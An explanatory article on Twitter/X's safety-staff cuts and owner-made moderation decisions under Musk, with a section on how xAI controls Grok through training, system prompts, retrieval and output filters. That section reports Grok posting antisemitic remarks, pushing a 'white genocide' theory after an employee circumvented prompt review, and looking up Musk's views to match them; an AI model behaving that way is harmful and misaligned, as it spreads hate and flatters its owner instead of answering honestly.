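# Twitter's trust-and-safety cuts under Elon Musk and xAI's approach to Grok safety

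## How Twitter moderated before October 2022, and how Grok is controlled

Twitter, renamed X in July 2023, is a social network where people publish short, mostly public posts. Elon Musk bought it in October 2022 and soon cut the staff who enforced its rules. In 2023 he founded an AI company, xAI. Its chatbot, Grok, answers questions in private conversations and publicly through an account on X. Grok later posted antisemitic remarks and produced sexualized images of real people, which raises the question of whether xAI adopted Twitter's practices under Musk.

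Twitter's moderation and Grok's controls have little in common mechanically. At Twitter, a chain of people judged existing posts, while a chatbot's developer has to shape answers before anyone asks a question.

### One reported post at Twitter

Platforms use the term "trust and safety" for the staff and systems a company uses to write, enforce and review its rules against abuse. TSPA's *Approaches to Trust & Safety*, a guide from the trade's professional association, describes departments with sub-teams for policy, engineering, operations, product management and incident management. Yoel Roth, who headed Twitter's department until two weeks after the sale, said in an interview published by Poynter (2023) that the people who wrote the rules were a "tiny fraction" of everyone involved. Employees of contracting firms around the world did much of the frontline moderation.

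Twitter's reports for Germany give an unusually detailed public account of how the parts of its moderation system worked together. Germany's Network Enforcement Act set deadlines for handling complaints about criminal content, and under it Twitter published figures and a description of its procedure twice a year. The last report from before the sale covers January to June 2022.

In the spring of 2022, people in Germany could report a post that seemed to incite hatred against a minority, even if they had no Twitter account. Incitement to hatred was the most common complaint of the period, with about 236,000 cases. To report a post, they opened its menu, chose the section of the criminal code they thought it broke, stated whom it targeted and on whose behalf they were complaining, and signed a declaration that the report was truthful.

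The complaint went to a content moderator, an employee or contractor who decides whether reported or flagged posts break the rules. The moderator first checked the post against Twitter's own rules, and if it broke them, Twitter removed it worldwide. Otherwise the moderator checked it against German criminal law, and if it was plainly illegal, Twitter hid it only in Germany. Twitter acted on about 21,200 of the incitement complaints, and in roughly 13,500 of those it removed the post under its own rules. So even under a German statute, most of the enforcement applied Twitter's own rules, which a new owner could rewrite.

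When a post was unclear, a moderator could ask for a second or third opinion, or pass the case to senior specialists in safety and law. If the specialists could not settle it, they could take it to Twitter's in-house lawyers, who made the final decision, sometimes after consulting an outside law firm. In six months, Twitter received 829,370 complaints and sent seven of them to a German law firm.

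More than 150 people worked on these complaints, and Twitter employed only about a tenth of them directly. New staff had a three-week induction. A separate quality team checked a random sample of more than 42,000 decisions in the half-year, about 6 percent of the complaints handled. The sample included complaints on which moderators had taken no action, which were the great majority. Twitter acted on 118,938 complaints, about 14 percent.

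In its account of moderation in Turkey from June to November 2022, Twitter described the same tiers as in Germany, the same route to policy specialists and lawyers, and the same kind of quality auditors. It acted on about 27 percent of nearly 60,000 reports of hateful conduct there.

### Detection, launches and hard cases

Twitter's engineers built tools that found many violations without a user report. The simplest looked for patterns of words and could be deployed quickly when a new kind of abuse appeared. Others were machine-learning models trained on moderators' past decisions, so they needed a continuing supply of human judgments. For terrorist material and child sexual abuse images, Twitter also used hash matching, which compares images' digital fingerprints with a database of known illegal images and misses newly made ones. Moderators checked most of what the word patterns and models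 flagged before Twitter acted on it.

A faulty tool can do more damage than a faulty moderator. Twitter said it tested each tool before launch by having staff review every item in a statistically significant sample of what the tool had caught. Staff also estimated how many actions the tool should take once it was running, which they called "sizing". If the actual number later rose well above or fell well below the estimate, engineers, data scientists and policy staff examined the tool again.

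New features went through a different review. In September 2022 Jay Sullivan, who ran Twitter's consumer products, told a US Senate committee that staff from several departments assessed the risks before any major launch, and that the company would pause, delay or cancel a product if it could not reduce the risks. In *Testimony of Jay Sullivan* (2022), he also mentioned an outside panel, the Trust and Safety Council, which Twitter had consulted on 13 projects in 2021 and six so far in 2022. In December 2022, former members of the council wrote that it advised on policies and products but did not decide on specific posts or accounts.

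Other staff dealt with governments, police and outside organizations. They trained German police in how to contact the company and ran a "trusted reporters" program for groups with expertise in illegal content. A recently formed team, Strategic Coordination and Response, had followed the crisis in Ukraine since early January 2022, before the invasion. Relationships with outside groups and authorities mattered most in child protection. Complaint bodies submitted about 80 percent of the roughly 41,700 German complaints about child sexual abuse material on which Twitter acted, though this figure relies on how complainants classified themselves.

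The hardest escalations concerned heads of state. According to Roth, a team compared Donald Trump's posts with the written policies and made a written recommendation, which several other people reviewed. Roth told the audience that such decisions "should never be one person's call." On January 6, 2021, the day of the attack on the US Capitol, he wanted to ban Trump at once, but colleagues overruled him. Twitter made Trump delete three posts and banned him two days later when he continued.

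None of this made Twitter good at moderation. Its reports and testimony were the company's own accounts, written for regulators and legislators, so they are better evidence of how moderation was designed than of how well it worked. Roth was more critical, saying that decision-making was never Twitter's strong suit and that the company did next to nothing about Trump's posts for several years, partly out of fear. He also told Congress that Twitter had been wrong to restrict a 2020 *New York Post* story about Hunter Biden's laptop. But the design did allow a second person to object, at least on difficult cases and new tools.

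### The layers of control over a chatbot

A chatbot like Grok runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing. It writes a new answer each time, and no employee reads the answer before the user does. The developer can only set the conditions under which the model writes, which it can do in five main places.

The deepest level of control is the training data. The model picks up facts, associations and turns of phrase from the text its developer trains it on, and these are difficult to remove afterwards. The next level is post-training, in which the developer shapes the model's manner, refusals and opinions. Workers, whom xAI calls AI tutors, label and rate sample answers, and the developer adjusts the model toward the answers that score well. Training that rewards blunt answers about politics may also change answers on subjects that nobody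 thought to test.

The system prompt is much easier to change, because it is ordinary text. It contains the operator's standing instructions, which *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* describes as "served to a chatbot ahead of a user's messages". Users normally do not see them. A copy that one user captured in April 2025 (phrawzty, 2025, *Grok (x.ai) prompt*) first identifies the model as Grok 3, built by xAI, and then lists its tools, including web search and reading posts on X.

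Operators use some of these instructions to set the model's attitude. Newsday found that a prompt xAI published in May 2025 included the line "You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media." Other instructions supply facts from after the model's training. For example, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog a notice about export controls from the prompt of Claude, a rival chatbot. A prompt can also create a character. Grok has offered users a doctor, a therapist and a romantic companion, each with its own prompt, and 404 Media reported that the prompt for another persona included "You are a crazy conspiracist."

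Retrieval is the fourth layer. Before answering, the software can search for relevant text and add it to the model's input along with the question. Grok's searches cover posts on X, so strangers can influence its answers without access to xAI's systems. In July 2025 xAI acknowledged two retrieval faults in a statement that Willison quoted. When users asked for its surname, Grok searched the internet and drew on a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". When they asked what it thought about a topic, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said and tried to match it. xAI responded by editing the system prompt, which was quicker than retraining the model, although the cause was partly the model's training.

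The last layer is the output filter, separate software that checks a finished answer or image and can block it. Its weakness, like that of Twitter's detection tools, is that it catches mainly what its builders expected. In May 2025 xAI said it was forming a round-the-clock team to handle bad answers that automated systems miss, as reported in Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

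The times below are rough ones for chatbots in general.

| Layer | Who can change it | How fast | What would normally catch a bad change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer's research staff | Weeks to months, with a new training run | Tests of the finished model before release |
| Post-training | Research staff, using tutors' ratings | Days to weeks | The same tests, run again on each version |
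| System prompt | Any employee with access to the prompt files | Minutes | A second employee's approval, and trial questions |
| Retrieved posts | Engineers choose the sources; anyone on X can supply text | Seconds for a new post | Moderation on X, and the ranking of search results |
| Output filter | Engineers | Hours to days | Trials on harmless and harmful samples |

One employee can change the behavior of the whole service within minutes by editing the system prompt. The main safeguard is code review, in which a colleague approves a change before it goes live. xAI had such a process for prompts, but admitted in a May 2025 statement, reproduced by VentureBeat, that someone had "circumvented" it. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin wrote of an earlier episode that an employee had changed the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", in a remark preserved by Willison.

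After the May incident, xAI added a form of outside review by publishing its prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. According to SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, the collection includes templates for both the chat assistant and the bot on X. Readers can object to a bad line only if the published text matches the text in use. Willison noticed that a sentence xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 was not in the history of the published prompts.

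### Why errors by the @grok account are visible

Grok's features had about 117 million monthly users in March 2026, up from 89 million at the end of 2025, according to figures from a SpaceX filing reported in EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026). But in a private conversation, each user sees only their own answers and has little way of knowing whether a strange answer is an accident or part of a pattern.

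The @grok account, the version of Grok that replies publicly on X when a user tags it, has its own system prompt. On May 14, 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed that prompt. For a few hours the account kept bringing up "white genocide", a conspiracy theory about the killing of white farmers in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) recounts one such exchange, which began when a baseball podcast asked about a shortstop's statistics. Because the replies were public, anyone could see that the answer was unrelated to the question and find the same fault in other threads.

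Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies stopped within hours and many were deleted. Public exposure can therefore reveal errors quickly, but only after people have read the posts, and it works best on absurd errors. A slight political slant in an answer to a political question would be much harder to spot. Public errors can also feed back into Grok's answers. In the surname case, users had turned an earlier outburst into a meme, and Grok's search found it.

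### Who owned what, and when

- **October 27, 2022:** Musk completes the purchase of Twitter for $44 billion.
- **2023:** Musk founds xAI and, as Jonathan Stempel reported, launches Grok.
- **March 28, 2025:** xAI buys X's parent company, a date that *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026) takes from SpaceX's registration document for its share sale.
- **February 2, 2026:** SpaceX buys xAI, and X with it.
- **June 12, 2026:** SpaceX's shares begin trading, at a price that values the company at $1.96 trillion, according to WTOP News' *SpaceX stock soars in debut and makes Elon Musk the first trillionaire* (2026).

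## The cuts to Twitter's safety staff, 2022 to 2023

Musk dismissed Twitter's board and top executives when he took over, and mass layoffs began eight days after the sale. By the end of May 2023 the company had lost four-fifths of its safety engineers and more than three-quarters of its public policy staff. It still had most of its contracted moderators, and it emphasized them in its early public statements.

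### The layoffs and resignations of November 2022

On November 3, 2022, Twitter emailed its employees that they would learn the next day whether they still had jobs. Fortune (2022) reported that about half of the 7,500 employees lost their jobs. Musk wrote that he had no choice because the company was losing more than $4 million a day.

Roth, who still ran trust and safety, tried to reassure users and advertisers that Friday. He wrote on Twitter that the layoffs had cut about 15 percent of his department, compared with about 50 percent of the whole company (Dang, 2022, *Twitter exec says 50% employees lost jobs following acquisition*, Reuters). Some of his team also could not use the company's internal tools, because Twitter had restricted access the week before for what he called security reasons. According to Engadget's *Twitter’s Head of Safety says election integrity is ‘top priority’*,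 he said that the restriction had not affected most of the 2,000 or more front-line moderators, and that the daily number of moderation actions had stayed steady.

Musk gave a broader assurance, writing that Twitter's commitment to content moderation "remains absolutely unchanged." But Fortune (2022) reported that an employee who talked to the Associated Press that day, four days before the US midterms, expected the loss of so many colleagues to weaken the company's support for elections.

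Roth resigned on November 10, within two weeks of the sale. So did Lea Kissner, the chief information security officer, Damien Kieran, the chief privacy officer, and Marianne Fogarty, the chief compliance officer. Those three would have run the stricter privacy and security program Twitter had promised that May, when it settled with the US Federal Trade Commission over its misuse of users' phone numbers and email addresses.

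The contractor cuts followed on Saturday, November 12. Many contractors learned they had lost their jobs when they could no longer log in to Slack, the company's chat system, and the full-time employees who worked with them had no warning either. The newsletter Platformer, cited by NECN, estimated that Twitter had cut 4,400 of its 5,500 contract workers. In an email to the contractors, quoted by The Hindu, Twitter called the cuts part of a "reprioritization and savings exercise." One of those dismissed was Melissa Ingle, a data scientist who had worked on political misinformation, according to Search Engine Journal.

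Sarah Roberts, a scholar of content moderation, pointed out that almost all of Twitter's moderators were contractors, but that contractors also did many other jobs there (Fortune, 2022). The Platformer estimate therefore does not show that Twitter fired 80 percent of its moderators, although many readers took it that way. CBS News' *Musk fires outsourced content moderators who track abuse on Twitter* more cautiously called the number of lost contract jobs "untold". Figures the company later gave to a regulator suggest that most of the contracted moderators either stayed or had been replaced by the following spring.

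### The advisory council and the cuts of 2023

The day after the purchase, Musk announced a new "content moderation council with widely diverse viewpoints" and promised no major content decisions or reinstatements before it met. Twitter began reinstating banned accounts in late November without the council. In December the company disbanded its existing outside panel, the Trust and Safety Council. It later confirmed to Australia's online safety regulator that it had not replaced the panel with another body of outside experts.

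The old council had only advised Twitter, so disbanding it did not remove anyone who reviewed posts, but Twitter no longer routinely consulted outsiders before a launch.

In January 2023, Bloomberg reported that Twitter had dismissed more trust and safety staff in Dublin and Singapore. Ella Irwin, Roth's successor, confirmed to Reuters that Twitter had made some cuts. She said the cuts had not affected the teams who moderated posts every day, and that it made sense to merge some groups under one leader instead of two. Irwin left Twitter in June.

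Twitter had become X by the time it cut its election staff. In late August 2023, while reopening the service to political advertising, X said it was expanding its safety and elections teams. A month later, The Information reported that the company was cutting about half of its election integrity team, including the team's head. Musk did not deny it, writing "Yeah, they're gone" and accusing the team of having undermined election integrity.

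### The figures X gave to Australia's regulator

Until January 2024, outsiders had to estimate the staff losses from leaks and executives' posts. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, had the legal power to demand numbers. In June 2023 it sent X Corp., the platform's owner, a notice asking about its handling of online hate, including its staffing before and after the sale.

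The regulator extended X's deadline twice and still received some answers that were wrong, irrelevant or seriously incomplete, according to eSafety's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*. X filled in gaps after the deadline, and the regulator formally notified the company that it had not complied. The figures, published in eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024), were the first specific numbers X had given on where it made its cuts. The first date is the day before the acquisition by Australian time.

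| Category of staff | 27 October 2022 | 31 May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers focused on trust and safety, worldwide | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| All trust and safety staff, employees and contractors, worldwide | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| The same, Asia-Pacific | 111 | 61 | −45% |
| The same, Australia | 1 | 0 | −100% |
| Content moderators employed by the company, worldwide | 107 | 51 | −52% |
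| Contracted content moderators, worldwide | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| Content moderators employed by the company, Asia-Pacific | 39 | 27 | −31% |
| Contracted content moderators, Asia-Pacific | 2,014 | 1,868 | −7% |
| Public policy staff, worldwide | 68 | 15 | −78% |
| Public policy staff, Asia-Pacific | 15 | 4 | −73% |
| Public policy staff, Australia | 3 | 0 | −100% |
| Staff working only on hateful conduct, worldwide | 0 | 0 | 0% |

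X told the regulator that nobody had worked solely on hateful conduct on either date, because a broader team handled it together with other kinds of abuse. Twitter already worked that way before Musk arrived, so the last row does not show an effect of the cuts.

By the November 2022 estimate, Twitter kept only 1,100 of its 5,500 contract workers, yet the contractor row shows 2,305 contracted moderators six months later. Twitter may have hired many new ones. More likely, the 5,500 did not include most of the moderators who worked for outside firms, and the November dismissals mainly affected people with individual contracts, such as data scientists and marketing staff. The two figures can't show which explanation is right, but the table does not support the claim that Twitter had cut four-fifths of its moderators by May 2023.

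### How the 30 percent total conceals the loss of engineers

The 30 percent cut looks moderate for a company shrinking as fast as Twitter because the total includes contracted moderators, whose number fell by only 12 percent. They made up 2,613 of the department's 4,062 people at the start. The rest of the department shrank from 1,449 people to 544, a loss of 62 percent.

If Twitter had dismissed all 279 engineers and nobody else, the total would have fallen by less than 7 percent.

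The 62 percent figure is an estimate because it assumes that the worldwide total includes contracted moderators. The total's label implies that it does, but X's answers are inconsistent. For the Asia-Pacific region, X reported 111 trust and safety staff, including contractors, but more than 2,000 moderators, so it must have used different definitions for the two rows. The fall from 279 engineers to 55 does not depend on this assumption.

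Losing an engineer has a different effect from losing a moderator, because much of what moderators see depends on the detection tools that engineers build. If people start spelling a slur with a digit in place of a letter, moderators can remove every such post that users report, but the unreported ones stay up until someone updates the tool.

Someone also has to repair the tools when they misfire, and contracted reviewers cannot do this work. X still assigns it to engineers and data scientists, according to the company's account of its moderation for European regulators, which was on its website in late 2025.

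The damage also doesn't show immediately, because software keeps running after the people who wrote it leave. Roth's steady count of daily moderation actions in November 2022 showed that the tools still worked in the first week, but it was weak evidence that the system was healthy.

The staffing cuts don't necessarily mean an equal loss of safety capacity. The table counts staff and is weak evidence of their output, and a smaller team may be able to maintain a mature system if the old team was overstaffed. A reorganization can also change who is labeled "focused on trust and safety," and some of the work may have passed to general engineering teams. X reported slower responses to complaints about hateful conduct after the sale, which is consistent with a loss of capacity but could have other causes. The headcounts alone show only that far fewer people had safety engineering as their job.

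The effect of cutting public policy staff, who deal with governments, regulators and community groups, is easier to trace. Once X had no policy or safety staff in Australia, it had no formal contact with any First Nations (Indigenous) organization there up to the end of May 2023. X said it had worked with many such organizations in earlier years.

### The company's reasons and its early assurances

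Musk first attributed the cuts to Twitter's losses, which do explain much of them. By November 10 he was warning staff that the company might go bankrupt. In April 2023 he told the BBC that Twitter had gone from just under 8,000 employees to about 1,500, a cut of roughly 80 percent. The number of safety engineers and public policy staff fell by almost exactly the same proportion. These figures suggest that Musk neither singled out safety for deeper cuts nor protected it, even though some advertisers were leaving over safety. Mondelez, the maker of Oreo cookies, stopped advertising on Twitter in November 2022, citing a jump in hate speech.

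Irwin's argument about duplicated management is plausible for a department with parallel teams, but outsiders cannot check it. Merging two teams under one leader also eliminates only one leadership job, which does not explain why 224 engineers left.

Automation is the reason that fits the staffing numbers worst. In December 2022 Irwin told Reuters that Twitter was relying more heavily on automated moderation, had dropped some manual reviews and preferred to limit a post's reach rather than remove it. A company with that plan could reasonably employ fewer moderators, but it would need its engineers more than before. Twitter kept 88 percent of its contracted moderators and only 20 percent of its safety engineers.

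Musk also objected to much of the work itself. He had bought Twitter promising freer speech, and a platform that removes less needs fewer people to decide what to remove. He said that the election team had done harm, not that X could no longer afford it or that software had replaced it, so a return to profit would not bring such a team back.

The later figures support some of the early assurances better than others. Roth's figure of 15 percent covered a single round of layoffs, and nothing in the table contradicts it. He was also right that front-line moderators had been affected least. But his figure was out of date within about a week, when Twitter cut the contractors, and by the end of May the department's losses had doubled to 30 percent, with more than half of the employed moderators gone. Irwin's statement in January had the same weakness. Both executives answered a question about safety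 by pointing to the people who review posts, the largest group and the least reduced. Musk's claim of an unchanged commitment included no checkable number, and the 80 percent cut in safety engineers casts doubt on it.

### Moderator numbers after 2023

X did some rebuilding. In January 2024, shortly before a US Senate hearing on online child safety, it announced a center in Austin, Texas, with 100 full-time moderators who would work mainly on child sexual exploitation. That would have been about twice as many moderators as it had employed directly in May 2023.

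The total number of moderators kept falling. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which covers how online platforms handle illegal content, requires very large platforms to publish figures about their moderators at least every six months. X's first report, in November 2023, listed 2,294 moderators. Social Media Today's *Does X now have a lot fewer moderators than other apps* cited a later count of 1,849, or one moderator for about 297,000 monthly users, which was fewer per user than Meta had. The report on X's website in late 2025, which covers April to September, lists 1,275. Social Media Today put the number for the second half of 2025 at 1,059. That figure may be out of date, because the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* lists a further report from X in August 2026.

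X says that the moderators in these counts handle reports from around the world, though press coverage often treats them as moderators for Europe. The Australian figures support X's account. They show 2,720 employed and contracted moderators before the sale and 2,356 in May 2023, close to the 2,294 that X reported to the EU that November. Read as one series, the Australian and EU figures show a 61 percent fall between October 2022 and the end of 2025. Of the roughly 1,660 positions lost, 364 went in the first seven months, during the well-known layoffs, and most went after 2023, with much less public attention.

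The last two figures, 1,275 and 1,059, may not be comparable, because new EU rules on the form of the reports took effect in July 2025 and X may have counted differently. In the report that gives 1,275 moderators, the breakdown by years in the role adds up to 1,329. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the first reports under the new rules with the EU's public database of moderation decisions and found faults at all eight platforms studied. X sent the database almost nothing for the first 56 days of the half-year, and its median delay of about 31 days was the longest of the eight. Those delays concern records of decisions, not headcounts, but they are a reason to treat any single figure from X as approximate.

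English was the primary language of 1,117 of the 1,275 remaining moderators. German was the primary language of 69, French of 67, Spanish of 15 and Italian of one, though some of the other moderators could also work in these languages. About a third had been in their role for less than a year. Language coverage was already thin in early 2023, when eSafety, the Australian regulator, questioned several companies about child sexual exploitation. According to eSafety, Twitter said its moderators covered 12 languages, while Google reported at least 71 and TikTok 73.

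Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati's *Ugennemsigtige rapporter peger på huller i techgiganters indholdsmoderation* (2026), a Danish study of the eight platforms' reports, found that X had no Danish-speaking moderators in the second half of 2025. It had none in 2023 either. LinkedIn and Pinterest also had none, but Snapchat had 56 and YouTube had 24.

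## Reinstated accounts and rules changed by the owner, 2022 to 2024

Before the sale, several people reviewed Twitter's largest moderation decisions. Under Musk, moderators still judged ordinary posts against the rules, but he made the largest decisions. He announced many of them on his own account, where employees learned of them at the same time as everyone else.

### The promised moderation council

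On October 28, 2022, Musk promised to wait for a new council before reinstating any account or making any major content decision. The promise would have limited his own power, but Axios' *Musk* (2022) noted that he named no members and gave no timetable.

The same day, Musk had to explain the reinstatement of Ye, the rapper formerly known as Kanye West, whose account Twitter had locked that month over an antisemitic post. Musk said Twitter had restored the account before he completed the purchase and "did not consult with or inform me," as Michigan Public (2022) reported. Some later lists of the accounts Musk brought back include Ye's, but according to Musk, that decision came before the promise.

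In November 2022, Twitter began reinstating accounts, breaking Musk's pledge to wait until a content moderation council had convened. Twitter never formed the council. It first restored the comedian Kathy Griffin, who had impersonated Musk, and then the psychologist Jordan Peterson and the satirical site the Babylon Bee, which had both lost access over posts about transgender people. It restored Donald Trump's account next.

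Birnbaum (2022), in *‘Musk either changed his mind or lied’*, reported that civil rights leaders accused Musk of breaking promises he had made in a private meeting about hate speech, and that they urged major advertisers to stay away from Twitter. Musk answered in a November 22 post, which Firstpost reproduced, that a "large coalition of political/social activist groups" had agreed not to starve Twitter of advertising revenue if he agreed to the council, and that they "broke the deal."

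Musk did not name the groups, and his October announcement had presented the council as a plan for the platform without mentioning a deal. Even if there was a deal, the explanation is weak, because a council with diverse viewpoints would have protected users from arbitrary decisions, and the users had not broken any agreement.

### The polls on Trump and on a general amnesty

On November 18, 2022, Musk asked Twitter's users whether to reinstate Trump, whom the company had banned in January 2021. Users cast more than 15 million votes, 51.8 percent of them in favor, according to UPI (2022). The next day, Musk wrote, "The people have spoken," and restored the account.

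The poll probably did not decide whether Trump was reinstated. As Platformer's *Trump is restored to Twitter* pointed out, Musk had already called the ban "morally wrong and flat-out stupid" in May. The poll was also a poor measure of opinion, because automated accounts could vote and nobody outside the company knew how many had. The margin was 3.6 percentage points, so if a little under 4 percent of the votes were fake ones in Trump's favor, most real voters opposed his return. Musk knew about the problem, having spent much of 2022 arguing, in public and in court, that Twitter had more bots than it admitted.

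Trump said he saw no reason to come back to Twitter. He had his own network, Truth Social, and a contract that made his posts exclusive to it for at least six hours. He did not tweet again until August 2023.

Five days after the Trump poll, Musk polled users on a "general amnesty" for suspended accounts that had not broken the law or "engaged in egregious spam." Of about 3.16 million votes, 72.4 percent were in favor, according to Reuters' *Musk says Twitter to provide 'amnesty' to some suspended accounts* (2022). Hearing (2022), in *Musk is running a new poll*, put Twitter's regular users at 250 million, so roughly one in 80 voted.

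Even with the two exceptions, many people whom Twitter had banned for harassment or hateful speech could qualify, because much harassment and most hateful speech is legal in the United States. Employees had to work out for themselves which laws Musk meant and how bad spam had to be to count as egregious, according to Platformer's *Why some tech CEOs are rooting for Musk*. Musk had given them until the following week.

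In November 2022 Musk said he would never readmit Alex Jones, the broadcaster who had called the Sandy Hook school shooting a hoax. Musk's first child had died in infancy, and he wrote that he had "no mercy" for anyone who used the deaths of children for gain. No written rule about Jones's conduct had changed by December 2023, when Musk held a poll on him too. About 70 percent voted yes, and Musk reinstated the account.

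### How many accounts returned

By late November 2022, Twitter had begun restoring about 62,000 accounts with more than 10,000 followers each, Platformer reported. One had more than 5 million followers, and 75 had more than a million. Employees called the operation "the Big Bang." It was hard on the remaining engineers because restoring an account meant rebuilding its lists of followers and followed accounts, and Trump's account alone had 88 million followers.

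Twitter had started to restore the 62,000 accounts, but some may not have come back. Inquirer's *Conspiracy theorists back after Twitter amnesty*, an AFP story from January 2023, cites one expert's estimate that more than 27,000 accounts had returned after suspensions for offenses such as spreading falsehoods. The people readmitted included a retired general who had called for a coup and a conspiracy theorist who had urged Americans to burn voting machines.

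The only official figures came from Australia's regulator, eSafety. X told eSafety that it had reinstated 6,103 banned accounts between November 25, 2022, and May 31, 2023. It had suspended 194 of them, about 3 percent, for hateful conduct. X said it did not place any of the reinstated accounts under additional scrutiny.

Some news reports gave 6,103 as the worldwide total of reinstated accounts. The regulator understood it to cover Australia only. The other estimates support that reading, since a worldwide total of 6,103 would be less than a quarter of what the expert had already estimated by January. If the figure covers only Australia, the worldwide total for accounts of every size could be far above 62,000, because Australians are a small share of the platform's users.

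The figure of 194 can make the amnesty look safer than it was because it counts only accounts suspended under the hateful conduct policy, and Twitter had separate rules against harassment, threats and other abuse. The lack of follow-up is harder to defend than the reinstatements themselves. People can change, but Twitter could have given users a second chance and still checked whether they repeated the offense, which one employee could have done for 194 accounts in one country.

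### The end of the COVID-19 rule, November 2022

Twitter's 2020 COVID-19 policy barred potentially harmful false claims about the virus, its treatment and vaccines. From 2021, Twitter gave strikes for violations, and a user with five could lose the account permanently. Twitter stopped enforcing the policy on November 23, 2022, the day of the amnesty poll. It noted the change in a line on its website but made no formal announcement. 9to5Mac, citing a CNN report, covered the change alongside the reinstatements.

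Twitter could reasonably have argued for dropping the rule, because scientific advice had changed several times during the pandemic and moderators are badly placed to judge medical claims that experts still dispute. But it did not make that argument, hold a vote, or write a narrower rule against plainly dangerous advice, and it did not reverse the decision.

### Location data and links to rival networks, December 2022

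Jack Sweeney, a college student, had run @ElonJet since 2020, using public flight data to show where Musk's plane was. He had turned down Musk's offer of $5,000 to close the account. On November 6, 2022, Musk wrote that his commitment to free speech extended "even to not banning the account following my plane," although he considered the account a risk to his safety.

Twitter suspended @ElonJet early on December 14. The company did not change its written policy until that afternoon, according to Fortune (2022). The Intercept (2022) compared the new text with an archived copy from the day before and found that the ban on sharing a person's live location was new. The ban covered links to other sites and applied even to public information. Twitter then restored the account without explanation and suspended it again that evening. Musk said that a "crazy stalker" had followed a car carrying his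 son, but did not explain how flight data had helped the stalker.

The next evening Twitter suspended several journalists, including Ryan Mac of the *New York Times*, Drew Harwell of the *Washington Post* and Donie O'Sullivan of CNN. Many of them had reported on the dispute over the jet. Aaron Rupar, an independent journalist, guessed that he was suspended for linking to the tracker's Facebook page. In a statement quoted in MPR News' *Twitter suspends several journalists who shared information about Musk's jet* (2022), Ella Irwin, the head of trust and safety, defended the suspensions and said that Twitter made no exceptions to the day-old policy "for journalists or any other accounts."

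A vice president of the European Commission threatened sanctions, and a senior United Nations official said she was "deeply disturbed." On Friday Musk held another poll, in which 58.7 percent voted to lift the suspensions immediately, and most of the journalists soon had their accounts back. Vermont Public's *Elon Musk reinstates suspended journalists on Twitter after backlash* (2022) reported that Linette Lopez of *Business Insider* was still suspended that Sunday and had not heard why. She had posted court documents about Musk. Twitter kept the rule on live locations, with exceptions for public events and for locations shared after a delay.

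A rule against real-time tracking is defensible. Stalkers use such information, and other platforms restrict home addresses for the same reason. But Twitter punished Sweeney for something its written policy had allowed that morning, and its new policy was broad enough to cover a link to a Facebook page, which gave Musk a wide choice of whom to punish next.

The ban on links to competitors developed in the same few days as the journalists' suspensions. Twitter suspended the account of Mastodon, a rival network the jet tracker had moved to. FOX 4's *Musk reinstates suspended journalists on Twitter after poll* described how Twitter then stopped users from posting links to Mastodon and flagged some of them as possible malware. No written rule restricted ordinary links to competitors at the time.

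On Sunday, December 18, 2022, Twitter published a policy that prohibited accounts from promoting Facebook, Instagram, Mastodon, Truth Social and several smaller networks, including by linking to their own profiles there. Users objected immediately, and some of them were Musk's admirers. Twitter removed the policy within about a day, and Musk apologized and promised a vote before any major policy change.

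### The reach of Musk's own posts, February 2023

Twitter's main feed ranks posts largely by how users are likely to respond to them, and it stops any one account from filling the feed. On the night of the Super Bowl in February 2023, Twitter displayed a post by President Joe Biden nearly 29 million times and one by Musk about 9.1 million times. Musk deleted his post and flew to San Francisco to demand an explanation.

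Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system* reported what happened next, using documents and interviews with unnamed people. At 2:36 a.m. Musk's cousin James Musk asked engineers for urgent help, and about 80 people eventually worked on the problem. Managers had warned the engineers that they would lose their jobs if they did not fix it. By Monday afternoon they had written code that exempted Musk from the limits and multiplied the score of his posts by 1,000, which was enough to rank them above everyone else's regardless of content. Twitter lowered the multiplier after users complained but had not removed it by Tuesday.

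Some engineers thought there was a real fault and estimated that the feed was showing Musk's posts only about half as often as it should have. Another explanation was that so many people had blocked or muted him. The multiplier applied only to Musk's account, though a repair for either problem would have applied to every affected account.

Musk called the report "bogus" and blamed a "disgruntled employee," according to Fortune (2023). Engadget's *Elon Musk reportedly had his own tweets prioritized out of jealousy* quotes his fuller denial, in which he said six months of figures on his likes and views disproved the claim and mentioned a brief bug. But a six-month average would hardly show a boost that began that week. Users had seen his posts flood their feeds on Monday, and Musk had joked about it and promised "adjustments" to the algorithm. The evidence favors Platformer's account of those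 two days but does not show how long the multiplier lasted. X later told eSafety that, as of May 2023, it did not artificially amplify any individual account, which could be true even if the February report is right.

### A reinstatement after child abuse material, July 2023

The platform's written policy on child sexual exploitation was zero tolerance, with immediate and permanent suspension in most cases. In July 2023, within days of being renamed X, the company suspended a right-wing commentator with a large following who had posted an image from a notorious abuse case, apparently to condemn the crime. His supporters protested to Musk, who replied that only the company's child-safety staff had seen the pictures, and that X would delete the posts and reinstate the account for now.

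The words "in most cases" allowed an exception, and the published policy did not change. Someone who shares such an image in outrage is less dangerous than someone who trades in it, but the image shows the abuse of a real child regardless of the caption, and every new copy adds to the harm. The exception showed users that they could appeal a suspension under the platform's strictest rule, at least if they could get the owner's attention.

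### The defense of owner control

Musk's supporters point to the old system's failings. Users rarely learned who had limited their posts or why, and the careful procedures had not stopped Twitter from restricting the Hunter Biden laptop story. The journalist Bari Weiss, who helped publish the internal documents known as the Twitter Files, said that the old management "governed by its own whims and biases." The software developer David Heinemeier Hansson, quoted in Platformer, described Twitter as the main instrument for "ideological enforcement in the corporate sphere."

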